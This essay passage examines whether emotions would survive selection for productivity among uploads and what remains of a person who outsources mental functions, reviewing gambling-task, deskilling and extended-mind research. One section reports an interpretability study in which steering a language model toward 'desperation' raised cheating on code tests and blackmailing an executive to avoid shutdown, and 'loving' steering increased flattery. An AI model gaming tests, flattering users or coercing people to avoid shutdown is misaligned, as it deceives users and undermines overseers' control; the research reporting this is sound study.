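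Bostrom's argument relies on editing, but an operator who couldn't edit a mind could still choose which moment to save. The operator would save the lawyer when she does her best work. That might be a morning when she is happily absorbed in a problem, but if she makes fewer mistakes when she is frightened of losing a client, every copy would be afraid for its whole hour.

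## Does emotion help people decide well, and would it survive selection for productivity?

How fear affects the lawyer's work would determine whether an operator who cared only about profit saved her mind on a morning when she was frightened.

The word "emotion" can mean a state that directs attention, learning and action (the function) or what it is like to be in that state (the feeling). If the lawyer suddenly suspects that she has missed a filing deadline, the function of fear is to make her drop what she is doing, check the calendar and be more careful about dates for years. The feeling is the dread she experiences until she has checked. Competition can reward the function because it affects her output. It gives a reason to keep the feeling only if the feeling helps produce those effects, or if nobody can remove it without damaging the function. But the feeling may be the part of love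 or joy that the lawyer most wants to keep.

### Elliot and the gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio made the best-known case that people need emotion to decide well. One of his patients, whom he called Elliot, had a brain tumour and lost the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets, on both sides. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) report in *The somatic marker hypothesis* that Elliot's memory, attention and reasoning were normal or better in laboratory tests, yet he could not plan ahead and kept choosing unsuitable friends, business partners and activities. He and similar patients also had trouble expressing and feeling emotion, and Damasio came to think this was why they decided badly.

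Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that emotion narrows the options. When someone considers an option, the brain produces a bodily reaction, such as a tightening stomach, based on how similar choices turned out before. This "somatic marker" labels the option as promising or dangerous, and the person reasons carefully only about the promising ones. The brain can also save time by simulating the reaction without involving the body, which he calls the "as-if" loop. He thinks a marker can influence people who are unaware of it. If so, an emotion can guide a decision without being felt, even in an ordinary human brain.

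Most of the evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, which Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara and others designed to resemble real decisions. A player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. The experimenter tells the player that some decks are worse than others, but not which ones or how long the game will last. Every card wins money, and some also carry a loss. The table uses the schedule in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* and assumes the player draws from only one deck.

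| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Total after eight cards | Total after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | +$150 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | +$800 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $50 each | +$250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | +$400 | +$250 |

A player who starts with deck B is $800 ahead after eight cards, but the ninth card wins $100 and loses $1,250. Healthy players gradually move to decks C and D. In the first study, six patients with brain damage that included the ventromedial cortex kept preferring A and B to the end. Elliot played several times and never improved.

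Bechara and his colleagues then measured tiny changes in sweating, which alter how well the skin conducts electricity. Patients and healthy players both reacted after they won or lost. Only the healthy players also began to react *before* they took a card, and they reacted more strongly when they were about to choose from a bad deck.

In 1997 the same laboratory ran the game with ten healthy people and six patients, stopping at intervals to ask what they thought was going on. Before the healthy players could report even a hunch, they had begun to sweat ahead of risky choices and to choose better decks. About 30% of them never worked the game out, yet they played normally. Half the patients did work it out and still chose badly. If Bechara and his colleagues interpreted this correctly, knowing which option is better isn't enough to make people choose it, and someone who got rid of emotion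 to become more productive would lose part of her judgement.

### What the players knew

Players in the 1997 study answered only broad questions, such as what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. People often leave out things they know when answering such questions, especially if they are unsure. For *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), Maia and McClelland had 20 students rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the one they would pick if they had to stick with one. Another 20 students answered the original questions and played about equally well, so the detailed questions probably hadn't helped the first group work out which decks were best.

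When first questioned, after 20 cards, most students could already identify a deck that had been good so far. Throughout the game, they identified good decks more reliably than they chose them, perhaps because some were still exploring. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give a reason that justified the choice. The sweating could therefore result from what the students already knew.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, objected that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and measured no skin responses. They also said that the hypothesis requires the signals to be emotional, whether or not they are conscious. Dunn and colleagues call this a retreat, because it makes the hypothesis hard to tell apart from other accounts of decision-making. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*,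 measured both knowledge and sweating. After about 40 cards, most players knew enough to choose well. Until then, their anticipatory sweating did not differ between good and bad decks.

Elliot's failure may also have a narrower cause. The bad decks pay best at the start, so a player has to abandon a choice that has been working, which psychologists call reversal learning. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, conclude that trouble with reversal learning largely explains why patients with ventromedial damage do badly. When they rearranged the cards so that the bad decks had no early advantage, these patients did as well as healthy players. Damage to another part of the frontal lobes, which supports working memory, also led to poor play, so a bad score alone doesn't show a lack of emotion.

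The bodily part of the hypothesis has the weakest support. In one study that Dunn and colleagues review, six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that stops the nerves from producing responses such as sweating, played better than healthy people. Patients with severed spinal cords played normally. Defenders can reply that signals still reached the brain by some other route, or that the as-if loop took over, but Dunn and colleagues point out that these replies make the theory almost impossible to disprove. Still, the results are mildly encouraging for uploads, which might have no bodily responses.

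Recent work is divided. Duplessis et al. (2025) cite a meta-analysis in which anticipatory sweating had a small to moderate influence on choices in the task. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports two experiments with a simpler game, in which skin measurements gave the hypothesis little support. A 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, rejects the idea that decisions normally depend on signals from the body. *The Mind From Within* is more favorable to the idea, and cites evidence that people who perceive their own heartbeat accurately are less impulsive in some ways.

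Bodily signals therefore probably contribute modestly at most. But the critics have mainly offered other explanations for the results of a card game. Elliot's life fell apart even though he could reason, so something else he had lost must account for that. He may have stayed with bad business partners because he had difficulty reversing a choice. Dunn and colleagues discuss apathy, a known symptom of brain damage like his, as another possible explanation. A person who doesn't care about losing money has little reason to avoid a bad deck, even after working out which one it is. Apathy and difficulty reversing choices are both failures of emotion as a function, if that function includes caring about outcomes and learning from them, and both would make a lawyer worse at the job.

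### When indifference pays

The same kind of damage can be an advantage. Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, gave people $20 and offered them 20 chances to invest a dollar. Each time, they could keep the dollar or invest it on a coin toss that returned either nothing or $2.50. An invested dollar returned $1.25 on average, so the best policy was to invest every time. Doing so carried only about a 13% chance of ending up with less than the original $20.

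Fifteen patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion invested in 83.7% of rounds, compared with 57.6% for 19 healthy people and 60.7% for seven patients with damage to other brain areas. The groups invested at similar rates at first, then diverged because they reacted differently to losing. After a loss, the healthy people invested 40.5% of the time, while the fifteen patients invested 85.2% of the time, about as often as after a win.

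Those patients finished with an average of $25.70, and the healthy people with $22.80. Most of this $2.90 gap was luck, because investing in 26 percentage points more of the rounds earns only about $1.30 more on average over the whole game. The healthy players' choices are better evidence that emotion hurt them, since they held back after losses even though a fair coin gave them no reason to.

All fifteen of these patients had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, where a big loss is evidence that the deck is bad and players do better if they respond to it. In the investment game, everyone knows the odds, so a loss provides no new information and players do better if they ignore it. Shiv and colleagues draw a similar distinction between choices with known and unknown odds, although they say nobody yet knows whether the brain handles the two differently.

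An insurer that settles thousands of similar small claims faces something like the investment game. A manager who became cautious after each bad week would cost it money, and rivals with calmer managers would gain on it. A lawyer deciding whether to trust a new client is closer to the gambling task. The size of the stake matters too. Each bet in the investment game was a dollar out of about twenty, and someone who was equally unmoved by the risk of losing all their money would eventually go broke.

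According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Bechara took the finding further and suggested that successful investors might be "functional psychopaths", who either control their emotions unusually well or feel them less intensely. Shiv thought that many chief executives and top lawyers might share the trait. Neither had tested this. Shiv added that people with this sort of brain damage typically lose their jobs and friends, so any such trait that helps top lawyers must affect emotion much more selectively than the damage does.

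### Anger, guilt and other people

The card games and coin tosses leave out other people, who adjust their behaviour to what they expect someone to feel. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions benefit people by making their threats and promises credible. Suppose a client owes the lawyer $2,000, and suing him would recover the money but take time worth $3,000 to her. If she only sues when she would gain by it, a client who knows this can safely refuse to pay. If he knows she would be angry enough to sue anyway, he pays, and she gets her $2,000 without having to sue.

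Guilt can do the same for promises. A partner whom guilt would stop from stealing, even if nobody could catch her, is worth more to a firm than one who calculates each time whether to steal. This works only if other people can recognise the emotion, and Frank pointed to reputation and hard-to-fake signs, such as blushing, as ways they can. If guilt were easy to fake, a cheat could get the same job and still steal.

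Economists have studied the role of anger with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the split or refuse it, in which case neither gets anything. People refuse about half of the offers below 20% of the total, even though a responder who wanted only money would accept a dollar out of ten. Proposers seem to expect this, because most offer 40% or 50% but give much less when the other player can't refuse. The prospect of an angry refusal therefore gets more money for responders who never have to refuse.

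Refusal could be a calculated attempt to teach the proposer a lesson. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues tested this in 2009 with a game in which refusing cost only the responder, while the proposer kept his share. Between 30% and 40% of people still refused unfair offers, even when the proposer would never find out. Refusing achieved nothing, but we would expect it if anger commits people to act without first checking whether they will gain. The experiment does not show that angry people earn more over a lifetime, and anger also gets people into fights that a calmer person would avoid.

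These games also give reason to doubt that patients like Elliot are emotionless. Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found in 2007 that people with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers more often than healthy people do. The damage may dull some emotions while leaving patients less able to restrain anger.

In Frank's argument, anger makes a threat credible only while the angry person can't switch it off, and enhanced people and uploads might be able to. If the lawyer could take a pill that reliably calmed her before she decided whether to sue, and her client knew about it, he could once again refuse to pay without fearing a lawsuit. If she were an upload, her operator could restart her from a copy saved when she was calm. To keep the benefits of her anger, she might have to prove that she had given up the power to edit it.

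Other mechanisms can also replace anger and guilt. A firm whose software automatically sues over every unpaid bill makes the same threat as an angry creditor. If contracts, audits and software can guarantee good conduct more cheaply than guilt can, competition no longer favours people who feel guilty. Neither emotion would have much commercial use in an upload that exists for an hour and never meets a client.

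### Turning emotion down

Many people take drugs that may weaken emotion. Patients on selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most common antidepressants, often report emotional blunting, in which they feel less distress but also less pleasure. The effect of blunting on performance is hard to measure in these patients, because depression itself impairs thinking and the drug may be relieving the depression.

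Langley, Armand and colleagues avoided this problem in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (2023) by testing 66 people who weren't depressed. Of these, 32 took the SSRI escitalopram and the rest took a placebo, for an average of 26 days. They then played a game in which one option paid off more often than another, until the better option changed without warning. The researchers fitted a model to the players' choices to estimate "reinforcement sensitivity", how strongly past rewards and punishments influence what someone does next.

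In a standard model of this kind, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × *d*)),

where *d* is how much better A has seemed so far and *s* is the person's sensitivity. Suppose *d* is 0.5. Someone with a sensitivity of 6 chooses A about 95% of the time, and someone with a sensitivity of 3 does so about 82% of the time. Both have learned the same thing, but it has less hold on the second person.

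The escitalopram group had lower sensitivity than the placebo group. In a second game, a reward was also less likely to make them repeat a choice. However, the groups did not differ significantly in ordinary measures of the first game, such as the number of errors. Nor did they differ in memory, attention, self-control, moral judgement or how they played the ultimatum game.

Langley and colleagues suggest that patients may experience low sensitivity as blunting. That is an inference, because the only significant change in the volunteers' questionnaires was greater difficulty reaching orgasm. Other studies of the same drug found effects on different parts of learning. In *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, 64 healthy volunteers took escitalopram or a placebo, and those on the drug learned less from punishment. *Comparable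 roles for serotonin in rats and humans* reports that a single dose mainly slowed learning from reward.

An employer who gave this battery of tests to workers on escitalopram would have found almost nothing wrong with them. The tests may have missed something, because the volunteers were young and clever and took the drug for less than a month. But if a drug can make good and bad outcomes matter less to people while leaving most of their measurable abilities intact, an employer has little reason to discourage it. It might help in a job like the insurer's, though nobody has shown that it does. People's stated reluctance to alter their emotional traits would probably offer little protection, since many already take mood-altering drugs.

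### Emotion-like states in language models

AI systems offer another way to separate function from feeling, because researchers can turn an internal state up or down and watch what happens. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that distinguished each emotion from the rest. They could then add or subtract these patterns while the model worked, which they call steering.

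Steering changed the model's preferences. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model processed text about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. An activity previously tied with another would then win about 77% of comparisons between them. Adding the "hostile" pattern lowered the score by 303 points, which would reduce the win rate from 50% to about 15%.

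It also changed how the model behaved under pressure. In one test, the model had to write code that passed a set of checks, but no honest solution could pass them all. As the researchers moved from subtracting the "desperate" pattern to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. The "calm" pattern had the opposite effect. In another test, the model played an assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It chose blackmail in 72% of trials when the researchers added a little of the "desperate" pattern, and in none when they added a little of the "calm" pattern.

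Strengthening a useful emotion didn't always help, and reducing an unpleasant one sometimes made the model behave worse. Moderate anger made blackmail more common, but extreme anger led the model to reveal the executive's affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. Reducing nervousness made the model blackmail more often and with fewer moral reservations. Adding the "loving" pattern made the model more likely to flatter users and go along with their delusions, while subtracting it made the model harsh.

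This is some evidence that emotion-like states can be useful in a mind without a body, but little evidence about whether the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their results don't imply that it does. The patterns also follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, including the user's or a fictional character's, and don't seem to persist as a mood would. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model trained on human writing could learn how fear, anger and shame are related just by learning to predict text. Steering would then change its behaviour because it uses those concepts to choose words, even if it had no emotions of its own.

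When desperation made the model cheat, its written reasoning often showed no sign of desperation. An emotional function can therefore operate without visible expression, so tone is an unreliable guide to the emotions of an AI system or an upload.

Anthropic had in effect already changed these states when it took a model that had learned to predict text and trained it further to be a useful assistant. After this training, the model had more activity in patterns such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and less in "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". Nobody seems to have intended to make it gloomier. Sofroniew and colleagues think the change may have come from training it not to flatter people or become defensive. A firm that shaped uploads for useful work could likewise make them less playful without intending to.

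### What competition would keep

Removing emotion altogether looks like a bad strategy. A worker who didn't care about results, or couldn't learn from bad ones, would lose to one who cared and could learn. Competition would probably preserve whatever makes people notice danger, stay interested in a problem and change their minds after a failure, at least in work where the odds are unknown. This advantage shrinks where software can calculate the odds.

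Many emotions seem more likely to change in strength, or in what triggers them, than to disappear. Fear of loss is useful for a lawyer taking on an unknown client and harmful for an insurer settling routine claims, so an upload's operator might want copies with different amounts of it. Some nervousness may be worth keeping because it encourages restraint. Anger and guilt would stay useful among people who deal with one another for years and can't edit their own minds, but would lose most of their value elsewhere.

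The emotions most at risk are those that interrupt work without giving a competitor any advantage. *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* reports that disgust unrelated to the choice disrupted decisions in the gambling task, and few people would mind losing that kind of disgust. Grief is a harder case because it may result from the attachment that makes someone a loyal friend or partner. If so, removing it could damage something useful. But an employer whose copies last an hour doesn't need them to form lasting attachments, and could use a version of the lawyer's mind saved before she had anyone to mourn.

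The functions of emotion might survive without the feelings. Two uploads of the lawyer could both check the calendar as soon as a deadline is in doubt and become more careful afterwards, though one feels dread and the other feels nothing. If they cost the same to run, a client has no reason to prefer either, so selection does nothing to protect the dread. If the one without feeling needs 2% less computing, she can charge less, and where wages barely cover hardware she will eventually replace the other. The same would be true of joy in solving a problem if something unfelt could keep the lawyer working just as hard.

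This assumes that two such uploads are possible. The dread may be what makes her check, in which case an upload without it would miss deadlines. Or any system that performs the whole function may also have to have the feeling. The evidence doesn't settle this. Damasio's unconscious markers would be function without feeling, but Maia and McClelland removed much of the evidence for them by showing how much players consciously knew. The language model has at least some of the functions, but nobody knows whether it feels anything.

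The answer matters less for people who keep their own brains. An emotion's feeling and its function presumably depend on many of the same brain circuits, so a drug that preserved the function would probably preserve some of the feeling too. But an outside system can take over the function without changing the brain. If software tracks every deadline, the lawyer no longer needs to dread missing one. She would probably be relieved, and might not consider which other feelings she no longer needed.

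## What is left of a person who hands mental functions to machines?

A lawyer whose software tracks her deadlines has handed over one small mental function. She might next hand over arithmetic, then drafting, then the choice of which clients to take. Each step would save her time without requiring any change to her brain. In the scenario Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads hand over as many functions as they can.

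The scenario begins when researchers learn to isolate the parts of an uploaded mind that perform particular functions, which he calls modules, and connect them to modules from other minds. Uploads that want to stay competitive then stop doing things for themselves. To do their accounts, they buy time from a firm called Arithmetic-Modules Inc. They hire a professional language module to put their thoughts into words. Eventually they let certified "executive-modules" scan their goals, make their personal decisions and manage their assets.

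Modules from different minds might need training before they could communicate. Those that followed a common standard could work with more partners and would earn more, so Bostrom expects pressure to standardise. Connecting every pair of twenty modules with different formats would take 190 translators, but translating each module's format to and from a common one would take only twenty. This pressure would affect the lawyer even if she were very good at her job. Only the rest of her brain can use her knowledge of tax law, so it would be worth less to a buyer than a standard module containing no more knowledge than hers.

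Some uploads would prefer to keep most of their functions. Bostrom compares them to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. These uploads may enjoy doing things themselves, but they would be less efficient, so others would outcompete them over time.

The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society, with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything that exists today, but nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom calls this an "uninhabited society". He worries that the machines in it wouldn't be conscious. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. People already treat companies as valuable only because they serve the humans in and around them, and a company made entirely of unconscious modules would serve no one.

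Bostrom doesn't show that a large group of modules would be unconscious. An arithmetic module probably experiences nothing by itself, but the same is presumably true of a small piece of the lawyer's cortex, and enough such pieces, connected in the right way, make up a conscious person. The scenario therefore requires that the most productive way to connect modules doesn't produce consciousness. Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds to rule this out.

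### Why a mind might stay in one piece

Bostrom also doubts that outsourcing mental functions would always be an advantage. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module adapted to it, and both might have to fit the executive module. In that case, the most efficient bundle of abilities could be about the size of a human mind.

He cites the economist Ronald Coase as background to this question. In 1937 Coase asked why firms exist when their managers could buy every service they need on the market. He answered that using a market has its own costs, such as finding a supplier, agreeing a price and drawing up a contract. A firm does a job in-house when this is cheaper than paying the market price plus those costs.

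The same reasoning applies to a mind. Suppose the uploaded lawyer can do a calculation herself with $5 of computing, while a module can do it for $1. If it takes another $6 of computing to explain the client's affairs to the module and interpret its answer, outsourcing costs $7 and she does the work herself. If a common standard cuts that $6 to $2, outsourcing costs $3 and she hands the calculation over, even though the module is no better at arithmetic than before.

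The functions people keep longest would probably be those that constantly exchange information with each other. To judge whether a client is lying, the lawyer may draw on her memory of him, her ear for evasive language and her knowledge of what people hide from tax inspectors. Explaining all that to an outsider could take longer than judging him herself. But Coase's argument gives no particular reason to expect bundles of functions the size of a human mind, since firms range from one person to more than a million. Bostrom suspects that human-type minds may be best only under the constraints of human neurology. People can't copy parts of their brains or send signals quickly from one brain to another. Modules that could be copied and could exchange signals quickly might work best in much smaller or much larger groups.

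Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, treats our inability to outsource mental functions as one of several constraints that keep minds human. He compares losing these constraints to biologist Sol Spiegelman's 1967 experiment with viral RNA. Spiegelman put the RNA on a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a new dish, and repeated the process. The RNA no longer had to produce a protein coat, and the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. Sotala fears that people could likewise cut away one part of the brain after another until no conscious experience was left.

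The comparison is apt in that the RNA lost its unneeded parts because someone else supplied what it required, as a module supplier would for an upload. But the RNA only had to copy itself, whereas an upload has to earn a living. If its work depends on a faculty that no supplier can replace cheaply, competition will preserve that faculty.

### What happens to skills that people hand over

Nobody can yet detach a module from a mind, but many people already let software do part of their thinking. Researchers have begun to test what these people can still do without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous.

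In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. After its introduction, the centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

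In the later period these doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the software. Either that much practice wasn't enough to maintain their performance, or something else caused the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

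In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often doctors found adenomas in the Polish study and polyps of at least 5 mm in the Norwegian one.

| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, later |
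|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced, Norway | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the software was removed. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the one in Poland. However, the study would not have shown whether doctors had become careless about polyps smaller than 5 mm. The experienced Norwegians also found no more with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

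The timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when software marks polyps for them. That habit might carry over to the next day's unaided work and disappear after a few weeks. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI in medical diagnosis and concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

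Students face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. In a study of nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of them access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chat version did 48% better in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in an exam that all of them took unaided. Pupils whose version gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. The harm therefore seems to have come from letting the software do the work.

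A much-publicised experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025 is weaker evidence. Its 54 participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. As Zhou notes, the ChatGPT users showed the least neural engagement. That is to be expected when software is writing part of the essay, and it doesn't show that their brains had become less capable. Only 18 people returned for a final session in which ChatGPT users had to write unaided. Critics have objected to the small sample and pointed out that the people who did better at unaided writing had already practised it three times.

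Some ways of using AI may preserve skill or even build it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally, though the study included only six doctors. Budzyń and colleagues mention "cognitive forcing", which means making people think a problem through instead of simply accepting the computer's answer. Erler and Müller discuss a "Socratic" adviser that asks questions to help users reach their own moral conclusions.

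These designs give up some of the time AI saves. If the lawyer has to draft her own opinion before she sees the software's, she will finish later than a colleague who only checks the software's draft. Her firm might still require this if it needs people who can spot the software's mistakes or keep working when the software fails. If the lawyer were an upload, her operator could preserve the skill more cheaply by storing a copy of her from before she began to outsource.

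All of these studies concern skill, and none measured whether people had less conscious experience or less of a self. A doctor who misses more adenomas is still as much a person as before. The studies support the early part of Bostrom's scenario, in which people may get worse at what they stop doing, but they can't show whether the process would ever end with no person left.

### Whether the tool counts as part of the person

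Losing an unaided skill may not matter if the tool has become part of the person's mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue for this possibility in *The Extended Mind*, starting with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players need about a second to imagine a shape turned by 90 degrees, but only about 0.3 seconds to choose a button and turn the shape on the screen, and they often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If an implant did the turning inside the skull, most people would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

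Clark and Chalmers then make a stronger claim about beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes everything he needs to know. He looks up the museum's address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she consulted her memory. On their view, Otto himself extends beyond his body to include the notebook. The philosopher Brie Gertler considers the claim about beliefs more contentious than the one about thinking.

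This is a direct reply to Bostrom. Clark and Chalmers imagine people plugging modules into their brains, and say the modules' work would be as much a part of their thinking as if it had always been there. If so, the upload that rents an arithmetic module has rearranged its mind without losing any of it. Testing the Polish doctors without their software would be like testing someone after removing part of their brain, so we should expect them to do worse.

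But not every tool qualifies. Otto rarely acts without his notebook, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what it says. He also put each entry there because he had consciously accepted it, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this last condition is necessary. An assistant that writes a new legal opinion doesn't meet that condition, because the lawyer has never considered the contents. Oddly, the condition of automatic trust means that the assistant comes closer to being part of her mind if she signs whatever it writes, although most people would say that she was thinking less. If she reads every draft critically, it remains an outside tool.

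The reply also makes her mind easier for others to change. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto whose brain is exactly like his but whose notebook wrongly places the museum on 51st Street, and they conclude that the twin believes it is there. By the same reasoning, a supplier that updated the lawyer's tax module overnight could change what she believed. Clark and Chalmers accept that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, withdrawing the module over an unpaid bill might be closer to injuring her than to cancelling a subscription.

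A critic who is sure that a notebook isn't memory could also use the comparison with the brain to conclude that an equally crude store of sentences inside the skull wouldn't be memory either. The Otto story doesn't settle whether to draw that conclusion or to accept the notebook as memory.

Clark and Chalmers don't claim that experience extends into tools. They allow that the brain alone may determine experiences, and they think it far from plausible that consciousness extends outside the head in cases like theirs. Their argument could show that the lawyer's knowledge and reasoning survive in her modules, but it gives no reason to think her joy or dread would. Bostrom's uninhabited society is a disaster because nobody in it feels anything, so their argument doesn't resolve his worry.

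### Which functions could go

Suppose the uploaded lawyer hands over one function at a time. If she handed over arithmetic, few people would think she had lost much of herself. Erler and Müller make a similar point about a man who lets an adviser manage his retirement savings because he would rather spend his time on other things. Otto's case suggests that she could hand over factual memory too, because he still wants to see the exhibition and can enjoy it when he gets there.

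Language is harder to give up. Clark and Chalmers mention a philosopher who thinks best by writing and develops her ideas as she goes. If the lawyer thinks like that and a module writes for her, she will never have some of the thoughts that she could only have reached by struggling with a sentence.

Giving up decisions would change her more. Erler and Müller argue that someone who always defers to a moral adviser, and can only repeat its reasons, has failed to develop an important part of themselves. The executive module might choose well, since it works from her own goals. But people often revise their goals after regretting a choice. If she no longer makes choices, the module may keep acting on the goals she had when she hired it years ago. If it revises her goals for her, they may no longer be hers.

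Even then, someone would be left. She would have no say in where her life was going but could still enjoy it or suffer from it. Conceivably, a system could instead keep her knowledge and style of reasoning and pursue her goals skilfully, but feel nothing. Her clients might notice no difference. Clark and Chalmers's argument would give them some reason to call the system her mind, but Bostrom would say that nobody was there to benefit.

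A passenger, like the upload that feels dread, would cost money to run, so a rival made of the same modules without her could charge less. If competition pushed the price of the modules' work down to their running costs, their earnings would leave nothing to support her, though she could still survive on savings or rent.

This assumes that experience can be separated from the other functions and given up last. But experience may depend on how a brain combines memory, perception and choice, in which case it could fade as machines take over those functions. Or it might survive any replacement that does the same job, as some philosophers conclude from a thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time. Without knowing which is true, the lawyer couldn't know which functions were safe to give up.

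### Joining minds

Outsourcing could also make minds larger. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain that would work with it as closely as the brain's two halves work together. People could connect their exocortices to share memories and knowledge. An economist joined to a physicist might notice a connection between their fields that neither could have seen alone, because neither would have known what to ask the other.

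This would take far better interfaces than those now in trials. Between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain, and Sotala and Valpola think joining two minds would probably take at least millions of connections. The brain and the exocortex would also have to learn to interpret each other's signals, which might take months or years.

Sotala and Valpola expect selection to favour uploads that don't mind losing their separate identities. If employers copy only the best workers, as in Hanson's scenario, uploads that became even 0.1% more effective by joining minds could soon outnumber those that refused. Sotala and Valpola compare the joined uploads to bacteria, which readily exchange genes and don't need a strict genetic identity. In the extreme case, so many minds would share the same memories that it would make more sense to count goals than people.

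A joined mind could be conscious and might have a richer life than any of its members had before. But its members would no longer be separate people, with private memories and friends who are other people. The lawyer might value the physicist's knowledge and still not want to remember the physicist's marriage. Whether the end of separate people would be a loss depends on how much private memories and friendships matter apart from the experiences they bring.

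An exocortex could also gradually take over the functions of an aging brain, until the person existed only in the exocortex. Sotala and Valpola think the person wouldn't notice the transfer, because people aren't aware of where in their brains their thinking happens. Memories already move from one part of the brain to another without anyone noticing. But Sotala and Valpola don't claim to explain why brain activity comes with experience. If the exocortex did the thinking without the experience, it would presumably still report that everything felt normal, so neither the person nor her friends could rely on that report to decide when to stop the transfer.

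## Can a series of reasonable steps end in a loss nobody chose?

Someone moving her mind into an exocortex may find no obvious point at which to stop, because each transfer is small and she feels fine afterwards. She could end up in a state she would have refused to enter in a single step, without having made an obviously bad decision. This could happen because small losses add up, or because each change alters the person who judges the next one. She may also lose something without being able to tell.

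### Small losses that add up

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man wearing a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel any difference between one setting and the next. Each week he can leave the dial alone or receive $10,000 for turning it up by one, but he can never turn it down.

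Every week he seems to have a good reason to turn the dial, since he gets $10,000 and feels no extra pain. But settings that are far apart feel very different. If he goes all the way, he will have $10 million but be in so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0.

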